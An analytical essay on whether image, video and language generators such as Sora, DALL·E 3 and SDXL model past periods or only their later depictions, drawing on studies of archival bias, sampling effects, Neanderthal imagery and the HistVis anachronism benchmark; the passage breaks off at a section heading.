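# Generative models as simulators of the past: what their historical errors show about world models

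## What it means for a model to simulate the past

Generative models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text, images or video and produce new material of the same kind. Several companies that build them also describe them as simulators of reality. In February 2024, OpenAI described Sora this way, a model that turned written requests, called prompts, into videos of up to a minute. The launch page, *Creating video from text*, had dozens of sample clips, including one made from the prompt "Historical footage of California during the gold rush."

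No film footage of the California gold rush exists, because it began in 1848, some forty years before anyone shot moving pictures on film. Sora's clip of it shows a stream, rolling hills under a blue sky, a thriving town and men on horseback. Fortune (2024) quoted one viewer who wrote that it "blew my mind". Antell, Jenkins and Petrucelli, who work with archive film for a living, were more critical. In *Great documentaries reveal history’s truth. Unregulated AI threatens to distort it* (2025), they compared the clip to a western "where the good guy wins and rides off into the sunset" and called it a haphazard blend of real and Hollywood imagery. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, likened it to a blurry colour drone shot of a film set and noted that it left out women, children, anyone who was not white, and the garbage and pollution of mid-nineteenth-century mining.

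The early mining camps were overwhelmingly male, so the absence of women from a street in a short clip is weak evidence of an error. The all-white crowd is stronger evidence, because miners came from Mexico, Chile and China as well as the eastern United States, and Native Californians already lived there.

OpenAI made its larger claim in a technical report, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). Making such models bigger, the company wrote, is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Its evidence was that people and objects moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turned, that things often survived being out of sight, and that a painter's strokes could stay on the canvas. It also conceded failures: glass did not shatter properly, and in one clip a plastic chair did not behave as a rigid object while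 archaeologists dug it up. All of this concerns objects and motion, and none of it bears on whether a Californian town looked like that in 1849. But OpenAI's hopes extended to "the objects, animals and people that live within" the simulated world, and people live at particular dates. (The physical half of the claim has its own tests; Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, put the choice as one between world models and "sophisticated pixel predictors".)

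OpenAI has discontinued Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the decision in March 2026, along with OpenAI's statement that the research team would continue "world simulation research" for robotics. Other companies made the claim before Sora was released and have continued to make it since Sora was discontinued. The video company Runway described its own generator as an early and limited general world model in *Introducing General World Models* (2023). In September 2026, the company World Labs wrote in *Atlas* (2026) that world models "understand how worlds appear, behave, and evolve".

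### How the models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model takes part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to give the actual next token a higher probability. In symbols, training raises the average of log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it) over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The formula has no term for truth, so each token in a miner's letter of 1849 counts as much as each token in a western novel of 1950.

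Most image and video generators, including Sora, are diffusion models. In training, the network is given a real picture or clip with random noise added, along with a caption, and learns to predict the clean version. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the user's prompt as the caption. Sora did this on compressed video divided into small blocks of space and time, which OpenAI calls patches and compares to a language model's tokens.

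A phrase like "gold rush" can affect the pixels only through the captions. OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for every video in the training set. It also used GPT, its language model, to expand users' short prompts into long captions before the video model received them. If GPT added a saloon and a dusty main street to the prompt, the video model would draw them. Some of the western imagery in the gold rush clip may therefore come from GPT's description of 1849. OpenAI published only the short prompt, so nobody outside the company can tell how much.

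*Period conditioning* means steering a model towards a given time, and its simplest form is naming a date in the prompt. In a language model the date is just more context. After "In the spring of 1849, news from New York came by", words like "steamer" become more likely because similar openings continued that way in the training text. In a diffusion model the date is part of the caption, and at each step it shifts the image towards what appeared with similar captions in training.

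An image model that simulates the past can also reproduce the look of old photographs. In *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)* (2023), the media scholar Fabian Offert describes a request to OpenAI's image model DALL·E 2 for a colour photograph of a fascist parade in 1935. The result had the palette of early Kodachrome slide film, which the prompt had not mentioned, and steering the model away from such period looks took a great many extra keywords. Offert sums this up, with deliberate exaggeration, by saying that in the world of these models the last century happened in black and white and antiquity was "actually made of marble".

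Documentary makers saw the same problem with Sora. *Here's What Happened When We Prompted Sora With Taglines From Oscar-Winning Documentaries*, by anlen and Cizek, describes a panel in which Tabitha Jackson remarked that a date in the prompt produces sepia or black-and-white footage. Sarah Wolozin noticed shots from clearly the wrong era and blamed training data without year labels. She was guessing, since OpenAI had not disclosed the data, but her guess is reasonable because a captioning model that describes what is visible in a frame will often omit the year.

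The gold rush clip nevertheless came out in colour, probably because of the word "footage". There is no film from 1849 to imitate, so any moving picture with a gold rush caption was made later.

### What counts as a world model

A *world model* is an internal representation of how part of the world is structured and changes, which a system uses to predict or generate. The idea comes from psychology, where Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting. Mitrokhov (2024), in *Between world models and model worlds*, follows the term into machine learning, where David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived it in 2018. They trained one network to predict what would happen in simple video games and a second, much smaller one to play inside those predictions, which they called a "dream".

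In that work, the "world" was a racing track or a shooting game, which the training data could cover fairly well. Mitrokhov objects that developers later applied the term to models trained on internet-scale data and assumed that the data covers the world. That assumption is hard to defend for the present and even harder to defend for 1849.

The survey *World Models* (2026) found no accepted definition of "world model". It recommends separating predictive world models, which forecast what follows from an action, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sights and sounds without necessarily allowing any control. Sora was a simulator by this definition, but we can't infer from the label how it worked internally. Video generators and chatbots both predict what is statistically plausible, and Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* points out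 that neither has a clearly defined model of the world that it keeps updating. Engineers don't design such a model into them, but training might still produce something like it.

A well-known, small-scale example comes from 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when they fixed that unit at one and unfavourable text when they fixed it at zero. It had learned to track sentiment even though it was trained only to predict characters.

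Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use this case to illustrate a formal definition. They keep apart the world, the process of observation that turns the world into data, and the data. Let *w* be a state of the world, α the process of observation, and *f* the part of the network that turns data into internal activity. Let φ be a simple description of the world, such as "this reviewer is happy", and *g* a simple way of reading a value off the internal activity. The network contains a world model if, at least approximately,

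*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

Describing the world directly gives the same answer as reading the description off the network. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. If an equally simple readout works on the raw data, the network has not learned the model, because the data already contained it. For instance, counts of which words occur together already show roughly which capital belongs to which country.

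A network can pass a test like this and still go badly wrong, so it helps to separate a weak and a strong sense of having a world model, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) do in *Agentic Large Language Models*. In the weak sense, a model has a world model if someone can decode the state of the world from its internal activity. In the strong sense, the structure must also be coherent, forming one consistent model of the world instead of many local fragments. The model's output must depend on that structure, and the structure must give right answers in situations that the training data did not contain.

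Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, until the researchers introduced valid but unusual detours and performance collapsed. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. The same team also trained models on the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games passed the tests of coherence, while one trained on human championship games failed. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. Random play explores the whole game, while champions and sensible taxi drivers keep to a small part of what is possible, and a model recovers only as much structure as its data require. Surviving pictures and texts about the past are much more like championship games than random ones, because they cover what somebody thought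 worth writing down, painting or, later, filming.

### Three things a model might have learned about 1849

Li and colleagues distinguish between the world, the observation process and the data. For the gold rush, the world is California in 1849. The observation process is everyone who wrote a letter or took a photograph there, and every novelist, painter and film director who has depicted it since. The data are the files in the training set. A model that generates convincing gold rush scenes might therefore have learned what 1849 was like, how people depict it, or only which words and pixels go with the label "1849".

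If a model learned what California was like in 1849, its output should include details that the records support but films usually leave out, such as the Chilean and Chinese miners. Its output should also change correctly when the request changes. An image of the same valley in 1847 should show almost no miners, because nobody had found the gold yet, even if no picture in the training data had that caption.

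A model of depictions would reproduce both what films get right and what they get wrong, so its errors would tend in the same direction. The media scholar Roland Meyer sees AI as this kind of model. DIZH's *AI-generated history videos* (2025) quotes him as saying that it "merely recombines the images we have already formed of the past". "Merely" may understate what such a model can learn. Westerns have their own consistent geography, wardrobe and manners, and a model that could produce a scene no director ever shot, with every detail true to the genre, would have a world model of westerns in the strong sense. If asked for a scene from 1847, it would probably still produce a town from a western.

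If the model has only associations with the label, there is no reason for the details to fit together. We would expect errors such as a plausible hat next to a rifle from thirty years later, or a sepia tint used to suggest age. The output should also depend heavily on wording. If the prompt describes the year without naming it, as "the year after the discovery at Sutter's Mill", much of the period detail should disappear.

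The launch clip fits depiction best, but it does not settle the question. Streams, hills and horses were present in California in 1849 and also appear in westerns, so only the crowd and the clean brook favor depiction, and both come from a single clip that OpenAI picked for its launch page. The answer may also vary within a model. Li and colleagues allow for *local* world models, which work only for some subjects or situations, and they suspect that a general-purpose system will have only these. For example, the same system could give the correct price of flour in a mining camp but show the street outside as it looks in Hollywood films.

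An obvious objection is that nobody, historians included, has access to 1849 as it was. Offert grants this as trivial, since the past reaches us only through media. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* sharpens the point for text, arguing that models of historical writing capture the structure of surviving archives, including their biases of literacy, genre and preservation, and do not simulate past minds or populations. To judge which inferences a model can support, the paper proposes a ladder of claims that runs from texts, through the discourse of a period, to a population. A model might be good evidence for how newspapers of 1849 wrote about miners but poor evidence for what miners thought.

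This limits what anyone could mean by an accurate simulation, but the period still differs from its depictions. Historians work from those same archives and correct the westerns by comparing records and asking who made each one and why. Where the records and the films disagree, one can check which a model's output follows.

There are few such disagreements about the present. People shot the existing videos of Tokyo on its streets, so the city, its depictions and the associations of the word "Tokyo" mostly coincide, and a correct video of a Tokyo street doesn't show which of them a model has learned. If a doubt remains, someone can film the street, and the new film can enter the next training set. No moving images from 1849 exist, and nobody can record any now. A historian may still find an unread letter from that year, but every new film about the gold rush adds to the depictions. A video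 model that gets the period right where the films get it wrong must have drawn on something else, such as the writing or photographs of the time.

How well a model's simulation of the past can be checked depends on the period. So much film was shot in the 1960s that depictions of the decade are close to the record, but there may be no record of a village in the year 900 to check the model's output against.

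## How records and depictions of the past become training data

Most people in the year 900 could not write, so nearly every text about their villages comes from the clergy and landowners who could. After someone records an event, the record must survive, a library must scan it, a website must caption or quote it, and a company must keep the result for training. Information can be lost at each step. In *Silencing the Past*, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) described the earlier part of this process. He identified four moments when silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they write narratives from them, and when later generations decide what mattered. He added that silences with different origins need different remedies. This also applies to training data, since scanning more newspapers will not recover information that no newspaper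 printed.

### From events to scanned pages

The bias towards people with money and schooling outlasted the Middle Ages. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whose news?* that Victorian newspapers had commercial reasons to reflect the views of the propertied classes, and that few addressed the working-class majority. Even a complete set of these newspapers would therefore give a lopsided picture of Victorian Britain.

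Many medieval texts are lost, but the scale of the loss can be estimated. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. It treats each medieval tale of heroes or knights as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. If many tales survive in only one manuscript each and few survive in two, many others have probably vanished. With *f*₁ tales seen once and *f*₂ seen twice, the number lost is at least about *f*₁² / 2*f*₂. Across six languages, 326 tales survive in one manuscript and 143 in two, which gives roughly 370 lost tales in addition to the 799 that survive. By this method, about 68% of the tales survive but only 9% of the manuscripts, and both figures may be too high because the method gives a minimum for the losses.

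About 81% of the Irish tales survive, but only 39% of the English ones. Older studies of the Holy Roman Empire, which Kestemont and colleagues cite, put survival at around 7% for ordinary manuscripts and 20% for expensive ones. Luxury books therefore make up a larger share of surviving books than of the books people once read.

Libraries have scanned only a small part of what survives. The US National Archives (2026) hold 13.5 billion pieces of paper and have about 500 million digitised pages in their online catalogue, under 4% of the total even if each piece has only one page. To find out which British newspapers had been scanned, Beelen and colleagues compared the British Newspaper Archive, a commercial collection of some 150 billion words, with Victorian trade directories that listed each newspaper's price and politics. By 2021 the archive covered about 20% of the titles once in print.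 The Liberal share of titles was roughly ten percentage points higher in the archive than in print, mostly at the expense of papers with no party. Early scanning projects had sought out political papers, but nobody had intended to favour Liberal ones.

Researchers often can't check how the texts were selected. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021) used about 48,000 books that the British Library had scanned in partnership with Microsoft, and noted that the criteria for choosing them remain unclear. Scanning also adds errors, because software transcribes old print poorly.

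A film about the period avoids nearly all of these losses. The studio releases many captioned publicity stills with it, and no librarian has to select them for digitization.

### From scanned pages to a training set

Once a text is online, its influence depends largely on how often it is repeated. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), the historian Jordan Sand asked three chatbots about the diary of a Japanese schoolgirl who wrote about the Battle of Saipan in 1944. Neither the private family edition of the diary nor Sand's translation for students is online. The girl was in the Japanese countryside and knew of the battle from newspapers. Google's Gemini Pro described her as a typist on Saipan and gave the diary's opening line as "Now begins our cave life", which Sand traced to a soldier's diary widely quoted in popular accounts of the battle. ChatGPT made up quotations. DeepSeek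 replied that it knew of no verifiable source.

Three answers to one question are too few to estimate an error rate, and DeepSeek's reply shows that a model doesn't always invent something when its data has a gap. Most English pages that connect Japan with Saipan are about the battle, so Gemini filled the gap with a person who was there, using the words of the battle's most quotable witness.

Captions matter in much the same way for pictures. CLIP, an OpenAI model, places pictures and texts in a common space so that a picture lies close to words that fit it. Offert used it to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for images of the Holocaust. The results, all black and white, included US Army photographs documenting the atrocities, but also a photograph taken in Spain in the 1960s on the set of the war film *Lost Command*.

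That search shows how CLIP matches pictures, and CLIP's matches have shaped training sets. The builders of LAION-5B, an open collection of more than five billion captioned pictures, used CLIP to remove pairs in which the caption did not fit the picture. A film still or a photograph of a weekend re-enactment with the caption "gold miners in California, 1849" passes this check because it does look like gold miners in California. I know of no count of such pictures in the large training sets, so their share has to be inferred.

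Captions also omit details. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of a filter for LAION's pictures, notes that captions may not identify people as white, because writers treat whiteness as the default. If a still from a western shows only white miners, the caption's writer will probably just call them miners, and a model then learns to connect that word with white men.

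The filter the audit examined scores each picture on how attractive people would find it. LAION's builders used it to make a smaller collection of pictures that scored at least 4.5. The audit found that many of the highest-scoring pictures came from websites where independent artists and photographers show their work. Captions that mentioned women were more common above a score of 6.5, and captions that mentioned men, Jews or Muslims were more common below it. A sharp, well-lit still from a film probably scores higher than a stained photograph from 1850, though this is my guess and not a finding of the audit.

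### A perfect fit to a film set

The result of the whole chain fits in one line. Let *x* be some feature of a scene, *t* a period, and *m* a type of medium, such as film stills or photographs from the time. Then

*P*(*x* | *t*) = Σₘ *w*ₘ · *P*ₘ(*x* | *t*),

where *w*ₘ is the share of medium *m* in the data about that period, and *P*ₘ(*x* | *t*) is how often that medium shows the feature. This is the picture of the period that a model learns if it fits its data perfectly. How common the feature really was can affect the model only through media that recorded it.

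Suppose a model's training set includes pictures captioned as gold rush towns in 1849, and the feature of interest is a main street of finished wooden buildings. Suppose also that only one town in ten (an invented figure) had such a street and the rest were mostly tents.

| Medium | Share of the pictures | How often it shows the street | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television stills | 55% | 90% | 49.5% |
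| Modern illustrations and games | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Photographs of re-enactments | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Drawings and photographs from the time | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All pictures | 100% | | 79% |

A model that fits its training pictures perfectly puts the wooden street in 79% of the pictures it generates. Training penalizes a model that uses the historically correct rate of 10% instead. The penalty is the average of –log₂ of the probability the model gave to what each training picture showed, so lower is better. The model that expects the street 79% of the time scores 0.74 bits per picture, and the one that expects it 10% of the time scores 2.66.

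Adding records has a limited effect. If the share of pictures from the time doubles to 10%, and film stills fall to 50%, the street still appears in 75% of the output. Changing the prompt can do much more, because the formula counts only pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. Suppose the user adds "daguerreotype", an early kind of photograph. If four in five pictures with that word in their captions are genuine, and the rest are modern imitations that show the street 80% of the time, the street appears in only 24% of the output. So the data may contain a fairly accurate 1849 that an ordinary prompt rarely brings out, but adding "daguerreotype" also makes the output look like an old photograph.

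### How generation exaggerates the typical

We have assumed so far that the model reproduces the proportions in its data, but the way people run these models usually shifts those proportions further towards the typical.

Language models have a setting called temperature, *T*. Before the model draws a token, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, so a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16. The 79% in the example would become 93%. Rare details lose the largest share of their probability, and something with a 5% chance turns up only about once in 360 draws.

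A low temperature can also turn a minority of the training texts into a majority of the output. Suppose 40% of texts describe a period with the same stock phrase, and the other 60% describe it accurately in six different ways, each making up 10% of the total. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.16 for the stock phrase and 0.01 for each of the others, so after rescaling the program produces the stock phrase 73% of the time. This figure is exact only if a single token decides between the versions. In a longer text, the program adjusts the probabilities at every token, and the effects combine in more complicated ways. Stereotypes tend to come in fixed phrases, while good descriptions vary, so low temperatures may favour a stereotype even where most of the writing is accurate.

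Diffusion models get a similar push from a different technique. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the caption and one without. The program then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction with caption + *β* × (prediction with caption – prediction without caption).

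A larger *β* makes the caption influence the picture more strongly. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), this roughly amounts to drawing from a sharpened distribution, which suppresses the less common kinds of picture. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the effect on a toy problem with two classes of points on a plane, where guidance removed the outliers but bunched the samples together in the centre of the data.

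Guidance, unlike temperature, favours pictures whose captions are easiest to guess, and these need not be the most common ones. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes the effect as more confident classification and less diversity. In another invented example, half the pictures captioned "gold rush" show a man with a gold pan and half show tents. Of all pictures of men with gold pans, 40% have that caption. Of all pictures of tents, only 10% do, because armies and holidaymakers also use tents. If guidance multiplies each kind's share by its percentage once and rescales the results, the even split becomes 80/20 in favour of the pan, because tents are less distinctive, though just as typical of the gold rush in this data. If period prompts behave as the toy problems suggest, guidance will push a model towards the distinctive features of a period and away from what it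 had in common with others.

### What happened with Neanderthals

Scholars have revised their picture of Neanderthals several times since the 1860s, so researchers can check which version a model reproduces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) tested this with two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, DALL·E 3 for images and GPT-3.5 for text.

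The researchers asked DALL·E 3 for digital art of a day in the life of a Neanderthal and generated 100 images, then another 100 with "based on expert knowledge of neandertal behavior" added to the prompt. Because DALL·E 3, like Sora, expands short prompts before using them, they repeated both runs with an instruction not to change the prompt, for a total of 400 images. They also had GPT-3.5 write 200 paragraphs on the same subject, half of them after telling it that it was an expert.

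For comparison, Magnani and Clindaniel took 2,063 abstracts of scholarly articles dated 1923 to 2023 from JSTOR, a digital library of journals. They used CLIP to turn every image, paragraph and abstract into a list of 512 numbers, and measured how alike two items were by the angle between their lists. For each kind of output, they calculated the average distance to the abstracts of each year, then averaged the 20 closest years to get a date.

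GPT-3.5's paragraphs most closely matched abstracts from the early 1960s, and DALL·E 3's images matched those from the late 1980s and early 1990s. DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts matched the early 1970s, and they seem to have made the images' dates slightly earlier. With the plain prompt, the images' average date was 1985.6 with rewriting and 1987.4 without it. Magnani and Clindaniel also grouped the abstracts by subject. Of the paragraphs from the plain prompt, 82% fitted none of the finer groups, and the expert line reduced this to 51%. For the images, the figure was 17%.

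I would not rely heavily on the dates. Twenty years made up a quarter of the years with abstracts, so about eighty years had them. Twenty of these picked at random would average somewhere in the 1970s or early 1980s, close to the result for the images. Chance is less likely to explain the early 1960s date for the text, but genre may explain part of it. A paragraph about hunting and sitting round a fire contains no genetics, so it will resemble older and more general prose whatever the model has read. Putting a few similar paragraphs written by living archaeologists through the same procedure would show how much genre matters.

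The pictures themselves are better evidence. Magnani and Clindaniel examined the image nearest the average for each version of the prompt. Most of the figures were stooped and hairy, with brows and faces too extreme even for Neanderthals. Muscular men stood in the foreground, and a child appeared only with an expert prompt. The technology, by contrast, was too advanced. The images showed baskets, thatched roofs, ladders, and even glass vessels and metal tools, all tens of thousands of years too early. The generated paragraphs were duller and safer. They mentioned only stone, hide and wood as materials, and they described Neanderthals tending fires but never lighting them.

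Magnani and Clindaniel attribute the results to limited access to research. Copyright and paywalls keep much recent work away from the programs that collect training data, so they expect models to rely on older texts and on free websites with dated information. They met the same barrier when they could download only 378 full articles, most from 1927 or earlier, and had to use abstracts instead. But they assume this explanation without testing it, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the models were trained on. Abstracts are also usually free even when the article is not, which weakens the argument somewhat.

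Access to research also can't explain the glass, because no archaeologist of the 1960s thought Neanderthals had it. The stooped body has an obvious source in depictions, such as the early twentieth-century museum dioramas that Magnani and Clindaniel mention. The glass and metal look more like a loose association with primitive villages in general. The mixture formula doesn't produce such scenes by itself either, because a model that fit its training data perfectly would put glass beside a Neanderthal only as often as illustrators did. DALL·E 3 probably combined parts of different pictures.

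### Synthetic footage as future training data

In July 2026 Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted a video of 1990s schoolchildren predicting how people would use computers. The video was generated by Flux 3, a model from Black Forest Labs, a company Andreessen Horowitz has invested in. Moore called the model "exceptional at generating historical footage". In *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet*, Matt Novak (2026) agreed that the clothes and the look of the video suited the decade. One child expects computers to do homework, and Novak found real children making the same prediction as far back as the 1950s.

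Such clips circulate and look real at a glance. The idea that they will end up in training data as records of the 1990s is conjecture, but it is plausible because companies collect video from the web. Whether a clip is mistaken for a real record depends largely on its caption. Moore's post named Flux 3, and Gizmodo, which published Novak's article, labelled its screenshot as AI-generated. Somebody who copies the clip may drop both labels, and then only a detector or a careful person could tell it from a home video.

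The effect on later models would depend on how much real material stays in the mix. In the earlier 70/30 split, if each new model fits its data perfectly, generates at temperature 0.5, and supplies all the data for the next one, the majority version goes from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. If half of every new training set is still the original data, the majority's share of the training set rises to 77%, then 81%, and levels off near 83%. This case is hypothetical, and a company that filters out synthetic clips would do better.

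So much real video of the 1990s survives that one generated clip of a classroom will hardly affect the training data. A generated clip of the gold rush would add to the westerns already in the data, with no real footage to offset them.

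## Generated images of past periods

An image model given the prompt "a person listening to music in the 18th century" has to supply the room, the clothes and the instrument, and choose a medium such as painting or photography. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, introduces HistVis, a collection of 30,000 images generated from prompts of this kind. The prompts cover 100 activities in 20 categories, including music, farming, religion and commerce. Each activity is combined with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), its successor Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), and FLUX.1 Schnell, all of which anyone can download, each made ten images for every combination.

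The prompts name no place, style or event, and prompts for the same activity differ only in the period. Consistent differences between their images therefore show what a model associates with each period.

### The medium as a mark of the period

To measure style, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained a small classifier on top of DINOv2, an image-recognition model, using pictures from the website WikiArt. The classifier sorts images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, and they used a separate measure of colourfulness to identify monochrome photographs. The classifier correctly labelled about 90% of WikiArt pictures not used in training, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on generated images.

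The *visual style dominance* score is the share of images that have the most common style:

VSD(*m*, *t*) = maxₛ *P*ₘ(*s* | *t*),

where *P*ₘ(*s* | *t*) is the proportion of model *m*'s images for period *t* that have style *s*. A model that made only engravings of a period would score 1, and one that spread its images evenly over the six styles would score about 0.17. The table gives the leading style and its score as a percentage. An asterisk marks a lead too small to be reliable.

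| Period | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL | SDXL, asked for photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting 88% | painting 86% | engraving 93% | engraving 83% |
| 18th century | painting 84% | painting 79% | engraving 89% | engraving 80% |
| 19th century | painting 58% | painting 64% | engraving 61% | engraving 51% |
| 20th century | colour photo 83% | colour photo 66% | illustration 35%* | illustration 82% |
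| 21st century | colour photo 84% | colour photo 94% | illustration 83% | illustration 90% |
| 1910s | monochrome 75% | monochrome 82% | monochrome 73% | painting 78% |
| 1930s | monochrome 77% | monochrome 79% | monochrome 73% | painting 51% |
| 1950s | monochrome 50%* | monochrome 54% | monochrome 66% | illustration 82% |
| 1970s | colour photo 91% | colour photo 85% | colour photo 33%* | illustration 70% |
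| 1990s | colour photo 95% | colour photo 96% | illustration 50% | illustration 56% |

SDXL rendered 93% of its images of the 17th century as engravings, while its successor, SD3, rendered 86% as paintings. Neither style is a mistake, since artists of the time made both and nobody took photographs. But nothing about the 17th century explains the difference between the models, so it must come from the training pictures, their captions or the way each model generates images.

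The models' images of 20th-century decades roughly follow the history of photography. All three models made mostly monochrome photographs for the 1910s and 1930s. FLUX.1's photographs were split almost evenly between monochrome and colour for the 1950s, and 91% were in colour for the 1970s. The models have evidently learned when colour film became common, which is a fact about how people recorded the century, not how it looked to them.

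The wording of the date also affects the style of the image. FLUX.1 made colour photographs 83% of the time for "the 20th century", although its images of the 1910s and 1930s were monochrome. SDXL made mostly illustrations for the 21st century, perhaps because few people mention the century when they caption an ordinary photograph of the present.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that colour photographs make up 38% of FLUX.1's images of the 19th century and 31% of SD3's, although real colour photographs from that century are extremely rare. These figures are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the models produce photorealistic scenes only from the 20th century onwards. The models may have drawn more on film stills and photographs of re-enactments than on real photographs from the period, or they may have combined a 19th-century scene with a modern medium.

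For the last column of the table, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried to override the defaults by asking SDXL for "a photorealistic image" of each activity and adding "black and white image" as a *negative prompt*, a description that the model steers away from. Engravings still dominated the three earliest centuries, though by about ten percentage points less. Paintings replaced the monochrome photographs of the 1910s and 1930s, and the share of illustrations for the 20th century as a whole rose from 35% to 82%.

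Asking for photorealism often produced fewer photographs. One likely reason is that people use "photorealistic" to caption paintings and computer graphics that look like photographs, and almost never to caption real photographs. The negative prompt against black and white probably made things worse for the early decades, because most photographs from the 1910s are black and white. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić take the result as evidence that stylistic defaults are hard to change by prompting. That may be true, but they report only one wording on one model, with the request for photorealism and the negative prompt added at the same time. Asking for "a colour photograph" might have worked better.

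A model can also use a suitable style but execute it in a modern way. For *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*, Asperti, George and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models 73 detailed prompts for paintings in styles from the past five centuries. In a public survey, people mistook the images for human work less than 30% of the time, even though the researchers had hand-picked the best ones. The main fault was that the images were too sharp and precise.

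### Modern objects in old scenes

HistVis also tests for anachronisms in two stages. First, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each prompt and lists about nine things that might wrongly appear in the image, with a yes-or-no question for each. For a prompt about listening to music in the 19th century, the list includes modern music devices, clothing and surroundings. Then three models that can read images (GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) answer each question about the finished image, and the majority answer counts.

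For each item, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compute two numbers:

frequency = images in which the detector finds the item / all images from that model for that period

severity = images in which the detector finds the item / images for which GPT-4o had proposed it.

Modern clothing had the highest frequency but a very low severity, because GPT-4o proposed it for nearly every prompt and the detector seldom found it. Modern ironing equipment was rare overall, since few prompts involve ironing. But in SD3's images of the 17th century it had a severity of 1, meaning the detector found it every time GPT-4o had proposed it. Audio devices such as headphones had a severity of 0.5 for the same century in both SD3 and SDXL.

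These item-level numbers may be unreliable. In the published tables for the 18th and 19th centuries, the last 21 of the 28 rows are identical across all three models, which looks like a copying mistake.

The overall rates do not depend on those rows. The detector flagged at least one anachronism in about 15% of SD3's images for the 17th and 18th centuries, 20% for the 19th and 25% for the 1930s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12–13% across the centuries, and SDXL stayed below 5%.

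De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić credit SDXL with the highest historical accuracy, but its engraving style may also explain the result. An engraving shows less detail than a photograph, so the detector may have more trouble recognising a modern object in it. SDXL may also have learned its engravings mostly from old books, in which case it would tend to include period objects when it uses that style. A fair comparison would match images by style, which the paper does not do.

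The headphones seem to come from the phrase "listening to music". Photographs with that caption mostly show modern people, many wearing headphones, whereas an 18th-century painting of the same activity is more likely to be titled something like "The Concert". De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić likewise suggest that the models rely more on the activity than on the period.

Some of the prompts make anachronisms likely. The paper describes the activities as timeless, but its list includes "communicating using a device", "navigating using a device" and "closing a register after a sale", and the cash register dates from 1879. It is hard to say what a correct image of somebody closing a register in the 17th century would contain. The anachronism rate therefore depends partly on how many activities have modern names, and a different list could have produced a much higher or lower rate.

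A smaller study found the same thing with telephones. Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén (2025), in *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI*, used Stable Diffusion to make images of Scandinavia in the 1930s and examined them closely by eye. Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past* reports that prompts for women talking on the phone in 1936 produced black-and-white photographs of women in period clothing holding mobile phones. Mohammadi Norén blames training data that heavily over-represents recent decades and mobile phones.

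The researchers chose 1936 because it was an unspectacular year and would show how the model handles everyday life. Cyclists in Scandinavia almost always had Norwegian mountains behind them, although Denmark has no mountains. For the writer Karen Blixen on safari, the model produced a passive woman leaning against a car, although real photographs show Blixen shooting a lion. For a meeting of three famous Scandinavian writers that probably never took place, it produced a generic scene with blurred faces. The researchers don't report how common these faults are, but the images show that they occur when the model is given a specific year and region.

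In the telephone images, the date changed the medium and the clothes but not the phone. From the frequent anachronisms, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić infer that periods are "not cleanly separated in the latent spaces", meaning the models' internal representations. They did not examine those representations, and their style results show that the models separate the 1930s from the 1970s quite sharply in at least one respect. A model might represent the date correctly and still draw a mobile phone because "talking on the phone" had a stronger effect on that part of the image. Only examining the model's internal activity could show whether this had happened or the model had mixed up the periods.

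### How far to trust the detector

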